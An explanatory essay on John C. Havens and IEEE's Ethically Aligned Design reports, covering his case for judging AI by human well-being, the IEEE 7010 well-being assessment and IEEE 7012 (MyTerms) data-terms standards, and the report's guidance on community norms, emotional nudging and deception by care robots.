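# John C. Havens and IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

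## John C. Havens and how the IEEE reports were written

John C. Havens is a writer and former actor who became the first executive director of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative), a volunteer programme on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a worldwide professional body whose Standards Association (IEEE SA) writes technical standards. Between 2016 and 2019 the Global Initiative published three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report on how people should build and use AI so that it serves human well-being. Other people wrote most of the report, but readers can easily take it for Havens's work because he argued a similar case in his own books.

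### From acting to IEEE

Havens came to the subject from outside engineering. He acted professionally for more than 15 years, according to his IEEE SA staff profile, *John C. Havens*, and was executive vice president for social media at Porter Novelli, a public relations firm. He advised clients including Gillette, HP and Merck on new media, according to his World Economic Forum profile, also titled *John C. Havens*. He also wrote about technology and its ethics for Mashable, The Guardian and The Huffington Post, and published the books *Hacking Happiness* and *Heartificial Intelligence*.

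The IEEE job drew on those skills, because it largely involved bringing people in and keeping them talking to each other. When Newman (2017) presented the programme for IEEE SA in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Havens was the contact for anyone who wanted to join a committee.

Havens is now IEEE SA's Director of Emerging Technologies and Strategic Development, and Global Director of IEEE Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability programme. IEEE SA also calls him the "Founding Executive Director" of the Global Initiative, which suggests that he no longer runs it, but gives no date for the change. He was still executive director when the last version of the report came out in 2019. Stanford HAI's undated biography, *John C. Havens*, lists him as both executive director and staff lead of Planet Positive 2030, so he held both posts for a time. IEEE's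 *SusTech Talk December 2025* (2025) calls him "Founding E.D." of the ethics work. The handover may have come with the programme's relaunch, which the Executive Committee agreed on in 2023, according to IEEE SA's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. That is a guess, since the job titles only place the change between 2019 and the end of 2025.

### A standards body takes up ethics

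A technical standard is a published specification, agreed on by engineers, of how a device should work or a process should run. It is precise enough for others to follow and check. IEEE's best-known standard is probably 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Companies have a practical reason to follow the Wi-Fi standard, because a device that ignores it can't connect to Wi-Fi networks. But a company can ignore a standard on ethics and still sell a working product.

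*Ethically Aligned Design* is a report, not a standard. The Global Initiative belongs to a branch of IEEE SA that exists, according to IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program*, to help "incubate" standards. Groups in the programme can write white papers and propose standards, but separate working groups draft the standards. Several of the Global Initiative's proposals became projects in what is now the IEEE 7000 series.

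Newman dates the first discussions to late 2015. In April 2016 IEEE announced the launch, under the name "The Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems", and planned a first face-to-face meeting for that August at a European AI conference in The Hague. Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE SA, spoke for the programme in the announcement. Havens's name does not appear in it. The volunteers later thanked Eileen Lach, formerly IEEE's general counsel, as a "strong catalyst" for the initiative. "Founding" in Havens's title therefore means that he was its first executive director, not that he started the initiative alone.

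IEEE said the launch was meant to get past both the "paranoia" and the "uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation and reduce fear. *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, an early account from Standards University, adds that a society has to define its ethical concerns before it creates the technology if it wants to avoid unintended harm. IEEE's prediction about innovation could turn out false, but ethical review might still be worth doing even if it slows a product down.

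### Three versions in just over two years

The volunteers worked in committees divided by subject. Each committee described "issues", such as the lack of ethics in engineering degrees, and followed them with "candidate recommendations". The volunteers labelled the first two versions of Ethically Aligned Design drafts and asked the public to comment.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
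| Date | 13 December 2016 | December 2017 | 2019 |
| People involved, by IEEE's count | over 100 | over 250 | over 1,000 |
| Chapters | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Feedback on the draft | over 200 pages | over 300 pages | not a draft |
| General principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The figure for Version 1 is the number of people whose input went into the document. The thousand or more people behind the First Edition are participants whom the Global Initiative had brought together from six continents, and IEEE does not say how many of them drafted any of the text. Feedback also came from outside. Privacy International, a campaign group, sent in comments on Version 1 and published them as its *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*.

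Version 2 kept the eight original subjects and added chapters on well-being, policy, classical ethics, mixed reality and affective computing (technology that detects or imitates emotion). It also raised the number of issues and candidate recommendations from over 80 to over 120. For the First Edition, the volunteers dropped three of the thirteen chapters and wrote a new opening one, leaving eleven. They also dropped the word "candidate" because, according to IEEE, the community had by then vetted the proposals and could stand behind them.

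The most telling change is in the general principles, the short list meant to govern the rest of the report. Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had "Prioritizing Human Wellbeing" in its subtitle and called increasing well-being "our metric for progress in the algorithmic age". Yet the four principles its volunteers wrote covered human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. They did not include well-being, the idea people now associate most closely with the report. The nearest thing was a broader aim to seek the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment. Well-being became a principle a year later in Version 2, whose *Executive Summary* asks designers to "prioritize metrics of well-being". The First Edition (2019) calls for it to be "a primary success criterion for development" and adds data agency, effectiveness and competence to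 the list.

### "A/IS" instead of "AI"

The name of the subject also changed. The launch announcement was about "autonomous systems". Version 1 dealt with "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems", or AI/AS. From Version 2 on, the volunteers wrote about autonomous and intelligent systems, or A/IS.

The First Edition prefers to avoid "the vague term 'AI'" and aims to make its ethical guidance apply as broadly as possible. It acknowledges that "intelligence" and "autonomy" are also hard to define, and offers working definitions. A system could count as intelligent if it uses algorithms and data to address complex problems, "including the capability of improving" by evaluating its earlier decisions. It could count as autonomous in a given domain if it can still accomplish its tasks when conditions there change.

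These definitions are hard to apply to some ordinary machines. A thermostat is autonomous in its domain because it keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, but it doesn't need an ethics report. A credit-scoring formula with fixed weights is harder to classify. It uses data on a complex question but never learns from its own decisions, and the wording leaves unclear whether learning is required or optional. Yet the formula can lead lenders to refuse people loans unfairly, and discrimination is one of the harms that the volunteers set out to prevent. It is also unclear whether a system has to be both autonomous and intelligent, or whether one is enough.

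A/IS is no clearer than AI as a definition. It does have the advantage that engineers can test autonomy within a named domain, for example by running a self-driving car in the rain, whereas "artificial intelligence" invites an argument about minds. IEEE has not kept to the term. On its page for the relaunched programme, IEEE SA uses "AIS" for "autonomous and intelligent systems" and, further down, for "Artificial Intelligence Systems".

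### Who wrote what

Raja Chatila chaired the Global Initiative's Executive Committee at the time of the First Edition, with Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice chair and Havens as executive director. The subject committees had their own chairs. Havens co-chaired two of them, the well-being committee with Laura Musikanski and the personal data committee with Katryna Dow. Francesca Rossi and Bertram Malle led the committee on embedding values in machines, and Nicolas Economou and John Casey led the one on law. Karen Bartleson and Lach led a separate editing committee. A sentence in the law chapter is therefore evidence of what Economou, Casey and their colleagues could agree on, but we can learn almost nothing about Havens from it.

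Havens's influence is most likely in the chapters on well-being and personal data, though he shared the chair of both committees. The principles added later also suggest his influence, since they match the subjects of those committees. Version 2 added well-being, and the First Edition added data agency, meaning a person's ability to access, share and control the data that make up their identity. As executive director, Havens may have pressed his own concerns. It is just as possible that every committee wanted a principle for its subject and these two succeeded, and the published texts do not show which happened.

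In Version 2, IEEE warned that the recommendations were the "informed opinions of Committee members" and did not represent its own views. The First Edition has a similar disclaimer and adds that the text may not reflect the views of every contributor. But a few lines away, the Standards Association's Board of Governors "endorses and offers" the same document to businesses, governments and the public in a resolution. The two statements are compatible, if a little awkwardly, because the board recommended the report as guidance for others to consider and did not adopt its contents as IEEE policy. Citing a recommendation as "IEEE's position" therefore overstates IEEE's endorsement.

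The volunteers were not free to publish whatever they wanted. The review before publication covered each chapter's maturity, its consistency with IEEE's policy statements, and IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. The three chapters missing from the First Edition dealt with autonomous weapons, extended reality (the new name for mixed reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do a very wide range of tasks at or above human level. IEEE gave "timing reasons" for leaving them out and said that it might publish them later. In minutes from December 2024, IEEE SA (2024) recorded that a separate initiative on extended reality had become a standards project, P7030, where the "P" marks a standard that is not yet published. To find out what the volunteers thought about AGI, readers have to go back to the two drafts.

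### The programmes that followed

The Global Initiative had an offshoot called the Council on Extended Intelligence, which IEEE SA's *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019) listed alongside the First Edition in March 2019. IEEE SA founded the Council jointly with the MIT Media Lab, which had been developing the idea of "extended intelligence", in which machines add to what people can do together. Havens was the Council's executive director. The Council worked on data agency and new measures of economic prosperity, "prioritizing people and the planet over profit and productivity". Havens's two committees had addressed the same concerns for a different audience. The Council's members included people from the European Parliament, the UK House of Lords, the OECD and the United Nations, who are in a better position than a software engineer to change how a country measures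 its success.

Planet Positive 2030 applies the same thinking to the environment. IEEE explains the name as a promise to use technology to give the planet more than people take from it. As with *Ethically Aligned Design*, volunteers wrote a compendium, *Strong Sustainability by Design*, and IEEE SA credits it with inspiring a family of standards, the IEEE 7800 series. Maike Luiken chairs the programme and is listed in *IEEE Building the Path to Sustainability with Technology* (Luiken, 2024) as chair of the working group for P7800, the project on sustainability, environmental stewardship and climate change. Another project in the series, P7802, on measuring and verifying cuts in greenhouse gases, came instead from an older activity on social impact, according to IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2024). In 2025 the programme turned much of its effort to organising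 local communities, beginning in Miami.

The Global Initiative continued without Havens as its leader. IEEE SA's description of the relaunched Global Initiative 2.0 credits the Executive Committee with the decision to relaunch and names no leader. Its stated aims respond to generative AI, which produces text and images. A subgroup is to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models. Other plans include toolkits for particular industries, a community of "AI Safety Champions", and a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which is to argue for building safety in from the start rather than only limiting risks afterwards. IEEE SA's *IEEE CAG Approvals* lists the programme among the activities renewed in 2026.

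IEEE SA's four goals for the new programme emphasise safety and do not include well-being. Well-being has its own group, the Global Flourishing Collaborative, which IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS) Communities* lists separately.

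## Why Havens wants AI judged by human well-being

The central question of *Heartificial Intelligence* (Havens, 2016) is "how will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?" Havens had begun by asking experts for the field's code of ethics while writing articles about AI for Mashable in 2012 and 2013. He and Byford discussed that search on Byford's podcast, in *36. Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens* (Byford and Havens, 2019). Nearly everyone had named the laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his science fiction. Havens decided that people would have to work out their own values before anyone could program machines to respect them.

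### Stories first, then the argument

Each chapter of the book opens with a fictional scene, usually about a man called John and his family, and then turns to the real technology and the issues it raises. In the first scene, a doctor tells John that his nine-year-old daughter will die of early-onset Parkinson's disease unless surgeons put a computer chip in her brain. John asks whether someone could hack her. Havens, whose own father had Parkinson's, writes that he would accept the chip. He uses the scenes to steer readers away from embracing or rejecting AI wholesale.

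Another scene, which appeared online as Havens's *Excerpt, Heartificial Intelligence*, is set in 2037, when a company is testing Spat, a robot cook for older people. The company uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes what people do and works out which goals would explain it. The testers remove all the chicken from the kitchen while Spat is making a curry. When the recipe calls for chicken, Spat picks up a robotic cat, which it classifies as a real one, and puts it in the hot pan.

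Havens chose the ending, so the scene isn't evidence about real robots, but it does illustrate the difficulty that people rarely demonstrate their most basic values. A robot could observe thousands of dinners without seeing a cook consider cooking the cat and decide against it. Havens also had a broader complaint about learning from behaviour. He told Beard in *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens* that companies that track people record what they do but never hear what they think or feel about it.

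### The values survey

Havens's remedy is to ask people. He had founded the H(app)athon Project, a non-profit that used smartphone surveys and positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well. He and a friend with a doctorate in the subject reviewed earlier studies and chose 12 values, such as family, health and education, that they believed people share across cultures.

Participants in the survey first rate how important each value is to them, from 1 to 10. Every evening for about three weeks, they score how far they lived by each value that day. At the end they compare the two sets of numbers. In a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Havens (2018) gave the example of someone who rates the importance of nature at 9 but scores 3 for living by it. He told Pellissier (2016), in *Tracking and Hacking*, that people who don't live by their values become less happy, and cited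 positive psychology for this.

But the participant may have a six-point gap because they love nature and have a job that keeps them indoors, or because they took the survey in January. Or they may care less about nature than they think, and gave it a 9 because that seemed the right answer. Havens trusts the rating and wants people to change their behaviour to match. A company that tracks behaviour assumes instead that people's actions show what they really value, and either assumption could be wrong for some people.

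Havens also wants machines to use the results. In his "Values by Design" approach, people would record their values in a form that devices can read. A self-driving car could then act on its owner's belief that they should give up their own life to save a stranger's. For this to work, people would need control of their personal data, which Havens had already written about in *Hacking Happiness*.

### From personal values to a test for AI

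One person's ratings can't tell a company what to build or a government what to fund. For that, Havens relies on well-being, by which he means how well a person's life goes over time, not a passing good mood. He doesn't set out his case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from his book, his talks and the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose committee he co-chaired:

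1. The people who build AI pursue what they measure.
2. They mostly measure profit, productivity and gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces.
3. These measures leave out much that matters, such as unpaid care, mental health and the environment.
4. Researchers can measure well-being well enough to use it.
5. So builders should make well-being a primary success criterion.

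### What builders measure

To support the first premise, IEEE's volunteers quote a 2009 commission that the French president set up to study economic measurement: "What we measure affects what we do". That is plausible, but companies collect many figures that nobody acts on. A hospital can survey its patients every month and still promote managers for cutting costs. It would be more accurate to say that builders pursue what someone rewards them for.

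Havens seems to accept this. He told Byford that it isn't enough for a company to add people and the planet to its accounts if it still maximises shareholder growth every quarter, and that all three have to count equally. The volunteers also admit that companies will remain under pressure to deliver financial results as long as the wider system puts those first. A well-being figure therefore needs backing from investors, customers or the law.

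Havens applies the premise to jobs. In 2018 he argued that a firm whose only aim is maximal growth has no business reason not to automate every job. The book argues more carefully that machines will be cheaper than people, though not necessarily better, so a company that never questions its growth targets is inviting automation. Taken literally, the 2018 claim is too strong, because a firm has a business reason to keep a worker if the machine costs more, makes expensive mistakes or drives away customers who want to deal with a person. But those reasons are all financial. A growth target doesn't include the loss to the worker, and the more jobs AI can do cheaply and well, the less those reasons protect workers.

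The second premise conflates profit with GDP. IEEE makes the same point about society as a whole, that people judge the value of A/IS largely by how much they add to economic production. That may be true of finance ministries, but no software company sets itself a GDP target. A firm's profit can also rise without any increase in GDP, as when it replaces a worker with a cheaper machine and sells the same service at the same price. Many AI developers also track user numbers and scores on technical tests, which the volunteers leave off their list of common measures. The premise holds only in a narrower form, that the measures used to decide whether an AI product continues are rarely about how its users' lives are going.

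### What GDP leaves out

The third premise is the strongest. Statisticians count a nursery's fees in GDP, but not the work of a parent who stays at home, because nobody pays for it. Havens points out that most of these unpaid carers are women. GDP can also rise when things go wrong, because cleaning up an oil spill creates paid work and drivers stuck in traffic buy more fuel. Economists already knew about these problems. Havens notes in the book that Simon Kuznets, who developed the measure in the 1930s, warned at the time that national income is a poor guide to a nation's welfare.

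A critic can reply that GDP is still a useful guide, since people in richer countries report, on average, more satisfaction with their lives. Havens tends to pass over this. He writes that the supposed link between GDP and happiness "hasn't proved true". That is hard to reconcile with the differences between countries, though it better describes some rich countries that kept growing without becoming much happier. Even so, GDP can't show whether a particular product improves well-being, because a family's spending on a companion robot adds to GDP whether the robot cheers up their grandmother or leaves her lonelier.

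In 2018 Havens argued for "GDP plus", which keeps the financial figures and adds other measures. One model is the genuine progress indicator, which Maryland and Vermont have adopted. It puts a dollar value on unpaid care and accounts for environmental damage. Another is New Zealand's 2019 well-being budget, which set goals for care, education and the climate alongside financial ones. Havens told Byford that New Zealand was tying its AI plans to that budget, and he wants companies to do something similar.

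### Can anyone measure well-being?

On the fourth premise, the volunteers write that there is now enough scientific agreement "that well-being can be reliably measured". They describe evidence from surveys that ask people about their lives, objective figures such as income and life expectancy, indexes that combine the two, and analysis of the mood of social media posts. They don't recommend any particular measure, and they accept that some aspects of well-being are hard to quantify.

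Surveys have two familiar weaknesses. People adapt, so someone who has been poor or in pain for years may expect little and report being content. Answers also shift with the mood of the day and with what people think the questioner wants to hear. An exercise Havens gave Pellissier illustrates this second weakness, although he meant it to show something else. Readers rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10, spend ten minutes listing five people they are grateful for, and then rate it again. Havens, who says the exercise is far from scientific, expects the second score to be higher. But if ten minutes of writing can change the score, it partly measures what the person has just been thinking about.

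The volunteers respond by using objective figures as well. If people say they are content but their health is getting worse, the health data can correct the survey answers. This helps, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give health against contentment, and no survey can settle that. The fourth premise holds up best for large groups and for one aspect of life at a time. It is weakest for giving one product a single overall score, which is how a company would most like to use it.

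### Should it be a primary criterion?

Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't automatically follow, because people whose bonuses depend on a well-being score have a reason to raise it without improving anyone's life. An app maker could survey users just after a pleasant conversation, or leave out everyone who has deleted the app. The volunteers worry about worse abuses, such as a government imprisoning journalists in the name of stability, or mistreating refugees in the name of national culture, and calling it well-being. They therefore treat human rights as "the floor, and not the ceiling". This rules out the worst abuses but does little to stop an app maker from manipulating its survey.

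People's interests also conflict. The volunteers describe a project on smart wheelchairs in which some users were delighted to get around more easily, while others expected to lose the company of the people who helped them. Havens suggested to Beard that self-driving cars might let an Orthodox Jewish family use the fast lane to get home before the Sabbath, but other drivers might reasonably ask why their plans matter less. The volunteers propose a discussion among everyone affected, with trained facilitators to stop powerful people from dominating it. This is a fair way to make a decision, but the participants may never agree.

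Judging AI by well-being can seem paternalistic, because many people don't want a technology company deciding what is good for them. Havens replies that they should decide for themselves, which is the purpose of the values survey. He also writes that "You can't automate your well-being", because lasting improvement takes a person's own conscious effort. The volunteers likewise want the people affected to help choose the measures. But if a user's own opinion is final, nobody can criticise a product that the user loves but that is ruining their health, and letting objective figures override that opinion would leave some paternalism in place. Havens wants both kinds of evidence and has no general rule for when they disagree.

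The argument survives these objections, but they are a reason to read it modestly. The First Edition calls for well-being to be "a primary success criterion", not the only one. Its volunteers also define well-being as separate from moral and legal judgement, so a product that makes people happier by deceiving them could still be wrong.

### IEEE 7010-2020

In May 2020, IEEE published a procedure for applying the idea. IEEE (2020) classes the procedure, IEEE 7010-2020, as a "recommended practice" for assessing how A/IS affect human well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, explain that a recommended practice is stronger than a guide, which describes what users can do, but weaker than a full standard, which sets out what they must do. The article is an insider's account, since Havens and his three co-authors all helped write the standard.

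The standard divides well-being into 12 domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Each domain has sample indicators (specific things to measure), taken mostly from established surveys and statistics. *Ethically Aligned Design* had listed ten areas and put feelings and life satisfaction under psychological health. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) contrasts this range with other approaches to responsible AI, which concentrate on bias and transparency. A developer who works through the domains might realise, for instance, that a product will add to air pollution.

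The core of the standard is a well-being impact assessment with five activities. The right-hand column below illustrates them for an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend. The illustration does not come from IEEE.

| Activity | What the organisation does | For an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis and engagement | Describes the system, its purpose, its users and its likely effects, then interviews users and others it may affect | Talks to users, including teenagers it never meant to attract, and to their parents and friends |
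| 2. Indicators dashboard | Chooses indicators, and records the source, domain and reason for each | Picks loneliness, life satisfaction, sleep and time spent with friends |
| 3. Data collection | Takes a baseline, then gathers data over time from users and from similar people | Surveys new users in their first week and every few months, along with similar people who don't use it |
| 4. Analysis and improvement | Looks for changes and uses them to improve the system | Adds reminders to contact friends if users become more isolated |
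| 5. Iteration | Repeats the process and refines the indicators | Checks whether the reminders worked |

The standard has no pass mark. Schiff and colleagues say that it leaves many of the next steps to the organisation, because they depend on the product. A company could find that its companion makes people lonelier, record this on the dashboard and keep selling it, although *Ethically Aligned Design* had called for builders to be ready to withdraw such a product. The assessment also needs sensitive data about users' health and feelings, which Schiff and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with privacy. In 2020 they had no case studies to report, since the standard was new. They recommended a group to help put it into practice, and IEEE has since set one up, according to its *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*.

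### Do AI companions make people lonely?

The volunteers had warned about a similar product in a hypothetical case, where a company rushes out a companion robot for older people without checking its effect on well-being, and the robot leaves them more isolated. Havens told Beard more bluntly that people who spend time only with robots will lose some of their empathy, and that research showed people losing human qualities they could never regain.

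*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

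This result has at least three possible explanations, so it doesn't prove that Havens was right. AI friends may take up time that people would otherwise spend with human ones. Lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend. Or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both.

The companion could even be helping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of teenagers averages 8 out of 10 for loneliness before using an AI friend and 6 after six months, while teenagers who never wanted one average 4. A survey taken then would show that the users were lonelier than the others, even though they had become less lonely.

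The baseline in IEEE 7010 would show that loneliness fell from 8 to 6, but not that the AI caused the fall, because loneliness often passes without help. The standard therefore also includes a comparison with similar people. If teenagers who also started at 8 but had no AI friend fell to 5, the companion may have slowed its users' recovery. Even this comparison can mislead, since teenagers who choose an AI friend may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. Assigning the companion at random would give better evidence. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to trace a change in well-being to one product, but they see this as a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them.

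Havens has been less careful about cause and effect. He told Byford that driverless cars could let families sit facing each other, as they would at a dinner table, and that reports had linked the decline of family dinners to drug use and suicide among children. But families that eat together may differ from other families in many ways that sitting face to face in a car wouldn't change.

### Well-being, intent and preferences

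An AI companion can completely satisfy both its operator and its user while the user's life gets worse. The operator, the company that runs it, may want it to keep people subscribed, and the user may want to talk until three in the morning, but the user's well-being may depend on going to sleep.

Havens often treats a user's values and well-being as if they went together, because he believes that living by one's values improves one's life. It often does, but someone who rates work at 10 as a value and also rates how fully they live by it at 10 has no gap in the survey and may still be exhausted.

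The volunteers say builders should judge the finished product by well-being, but they suggest making it only an "auxiliary" objective within the system, to be balanced against others. An educational program could aim for good test results and also for pupils' emotional development. Users could add their own preferences, such as a limit on use if the product leaves them stressed or isolated. A user of the companion could set that limit in the afternoon instead of relying on their own judgment at three in the morning.

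OpenAI, by contrast, takes faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around that value and four others: harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value, and a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is. Havens's survey rests on a similar respect for what people say about themselves, and OpenAI's values of care and harm minimisation leave room for well-being.

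OpenAI's starting point protects users better against paternalism, and testers can check much of it one reply at a time. Havens instead judges success by what happens to people over months. An AI companion could follow every instruction and still fail his criterion if its users ended the year with fewer friends than similar people who had never installed it.

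## What Ethically Aligned Design asks of AI systems and their makers

Well-being is one of eight general principles in the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE's volunteers meant the principles to cover every kind of A/IS, from care robots to chatbots:

1. Human rights: A/IS must respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: makers must adopt increased well-being as a primary success criterion.
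3. Data agency: makers must let people access and securely share their data, so that they keep control of their identity.
4. Effectiveness: makers and operators must provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
5. Transparency: people must always be able to discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. Accountability: a system must provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
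7. Awareness of misuse: makers must guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. Competence: makers must specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators must adhere to it.

The volunteers worded most of these demands with "shall", which marks a requirement in a technical standard. But the report isn't binding, and no maker could fully meet some of the demands. Nobody can foresee "all potential misuses" of a chatbot, for example. Transparency and accountability are just as hard to achieve for systems built on neural networks, because engineers often can't explain why such a system gave a particular answer.

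In Version 1, IEEE's volunteers were more realistic about this, expecting that developers would be unable to guarantee how their systems behave in every circumstance. They asked for something like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could trace the computations behind a harmful result. That would help after an accident, but a trace of computations does not give an unambiguous rationale for what the system did.

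Other chapters apply the principles to particular fields. The volunteers writing on classical ethics draw on traditions from Aristotle to Confucianism and Ubuntu, and ask whether decisions by a machine without morals can have moral consequences. The methods chapter describes values-based design, in which makers find out what affected people value and turn those values into requirements. The volunteers writing on sustainable development want affordable internet access so that people anywhere can benefit from A/IS, and suggest measuring progress against the United Nations' development goals. The mixed reality chapter, which appears only in Version 2, covers identity and privacy when technology blends virtual objects with people's surroundings. The policy committee wants governments to build technical expertise, regulate for public safety and educate the public. The law committee would treat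 A/IS as property, and asks governments and industry to name the decisions that people should never delegate to a machine.

### Data agency and the "accept" button

Havens made the case for data agency before the Global Initiative existed. In *Hacking Happiness* (2014), he argued that companies were already tracking people and profiting from the data. He wanted people to collect data about themselves, use it to learn what makes their lives better, and decide who else could have it.

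The data committee, which Havens co-chaired with Katryna Dow, wrote in Version 1 that personal data are worth more to other people than to the person they describe. Companies protect themselves with long agreements, and users click "accept" because they want the service. Suppose someone lets a running app record their location to map their runs, and the company later sells the records to an insurer. The user clicked "accept" but never decided whether an insurer should have the records. The First Edition therefore calls for exchanges of data to be "safe, specific, and finite", and for policies that make people aware of what can happen when companies combine or resell their data.

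The committee proposed reversing the agreement, so that people would set their terms once and hundreds of organisations would have to conform to them. A software agent would answer each request, since nobody has time to do so personally. The runner's agent could let the app use location for maps but refuse the sale to the insurer.

Two standards projects took up the idea. The request for P7006, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), came from Havens's email address and named Dow as chair. It describes a personal AI that acts as its owner's proxy when machines make decisions with other machines. The owner controls the AI's "inputs, learning, ethics, rules and values". The group hoped to finish in August 2018. IEEE's authorisation ran until the end of 2021, and there is no sign that a standard followed.

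P7012 was more modest, and it succeeded. IEEE authorised the project in December 2017 and published the result in January 2026 as IEEE 7012-2025, with the nickname MyTerms. According to IEEE (2026), it works as follows:

1. An independent body that is not a business keeps a list of standard agreements, much as Creative Commons keeps a set of licences for artists.
2. A person's software points a website, app or AI agent to the agreement the person prefers, or to several acceptable ones.
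3. The company's software accepts one or declines. The standard doesn't cover haggling over the terms.
4. If both sides agree, they sign electronically, and each keeps a matching record for any later audit or dispute.

This agent needs far less judgement than the one in P7006, because it only has to present terms its owner has already chosen. It also doesn't need a detailed model of its owner's values, and such a model would attract thieves.

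Kirkus, the American book review magazine, regarded Havens's vision of personal control over data as a rosy hope. That was fair in 2014, but Havens can now point to a working procedure and to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to move their data to another company and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's revenue. InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) presents the new standard as an attempt to replace cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors.

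But a company can still decline every agreement on the list, and a person who needs the service will probably give in. An earlier browser setting, Do Not Track, let people ask websites not to follow them, and most websites ignored it. In IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*, the supporters of MyTerms complain that companies routinely disregard people's cookie choices too. A signed contract is harder to disregard, because the user has a record to take to court. Yet the supporters say they still have to "bridge the gap" between the standard and real-world adoption. Kirkus's doubt was really about whether companies would give up control, and a standard can't make them do that, though a law requiring websites to respond might.

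Even full adoption would not resolve conflicts over data that belong to several people at once, such as a family's genetic records or a photo of a party. An agent that follows one person's wishes can't settle a dispute between a sister who wants to upload her DNA and a brother who objects. The data committee admitted in Version 1 that its approach was largely Western and could neglect information as a shared resource.

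### Teaching machines a community's norms

A norm is a rule of conduct that a particular community expects its members, and machines acting among them, to follow. The committee on embedding values started with norms because they are more specific than values. A rule such as "don't read a patient's notes aloud in the waiting room" is easier to program than a value such as "respect".

Ethically Aligned Design describes three steps for building a community's norms into an AI system. Developers first identify the norms of the community where the system will operate, especially those that apply to its task. They can observe people, interview them and run surveys, and they must repeat this periodically because norms change. Next they implement the norms, either as explicit rules or by having the system learn from examples and instruction. Finally they check whether the system follows the norms,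 whether people accept its behaviour, and whether it disadvantages any group.

Havens gives the example of a robot's eye contact. In some cultures people expect a listener to look at them, while in others a younger person who holds an elder's gaze seems rude. The affective computing committee warns in the First Edition that direct eye contact is necessary in some interactions and causes misunderstandings in others. It suggests cultural "add-ons" that people can switch on and off.

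Suppose a hospital wants a robot to greet patients. Interviews might show that the right amount of eye contact depends on age, sex and status as well as culture, so one setting for each country would be too crude. A hospital in a large city also serves many communities. If the robot guessed a patient's culture from their face or name, it would often be wrong, and it might insult people even when it was right. A safer design would start with brief eye contact and adjust to how the patient responds.

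But the adjustment could fail too. The volunteers point out that facial expressions may differ between cultures, so a system that learned to read them in one place may misread them elsewhere. The evaluation would therefore have to compare groups of patients instead of reporting one average. It might also show that patients don't want a robot to look at them as a nurse would, particularly if its eyes are cameras. The three steps handle this case fairly well because the patients are the ones who know whether the robot is rude.

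The procedure fails when the community's norm is unjust. In a town where most residents expect landlords to turn away members of an ethnic minority, a company building software to choose tenants could identify this norm accurately, implement it faultlessly, and win the residents' approval. Nothing in the procedure would stop the company, because no step tests whether the community's expectation is right.

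The volunteers answer with their first general principle, which puts internationally recognised human rights above local custom. That is enough in the housing case, because treaties against racial discrimination clearly rule out the norm. But the volunteers concede that programming human rights directly into a machine "may be difficult or impossible", because how those rights apply depends on context. People have to interpret them, and they will not always agree. For example, parents might expect a household robot to report everything their 15-year-old tells it. They can appeal to their duty to guide the child, and the child can appeal to a right to privacy, both of which the Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises.

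### Emotional influence and nudging

The First Edition's general rule for systems that detect or imitate emotion is that they should not cause harm by "amplifying or dampening human emotional experience". This allows a lot, including a chatbot that calms someone down after a bad day, which dampens an emotion but probably doesn't harm anyone.

*Ethically Aligned Design* also permits nudging, or subtly steering people, under certain conditions. Makers should study the ethics and likely effects of a nudge before releasing it. Users should opt in, be able to recognise a nudge, and be free to reject it. Children and others who can't give informed consent need extra protection. Systems that form intimate relationships with people must not manipulate them psychologically without their informed consent.

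Ethically Aligned Design generally accepts deception by an AI system only when it benefits the person deceived, and calls for an outside authority to certify the maker's reasons. For example, a care robot might tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work, because the truth would make her grieve again every day. Some families would be grateful for this, and others would find it disrespectful. The woman can't meaningfully opt in, so other people have to judge whether the deception benefits her.

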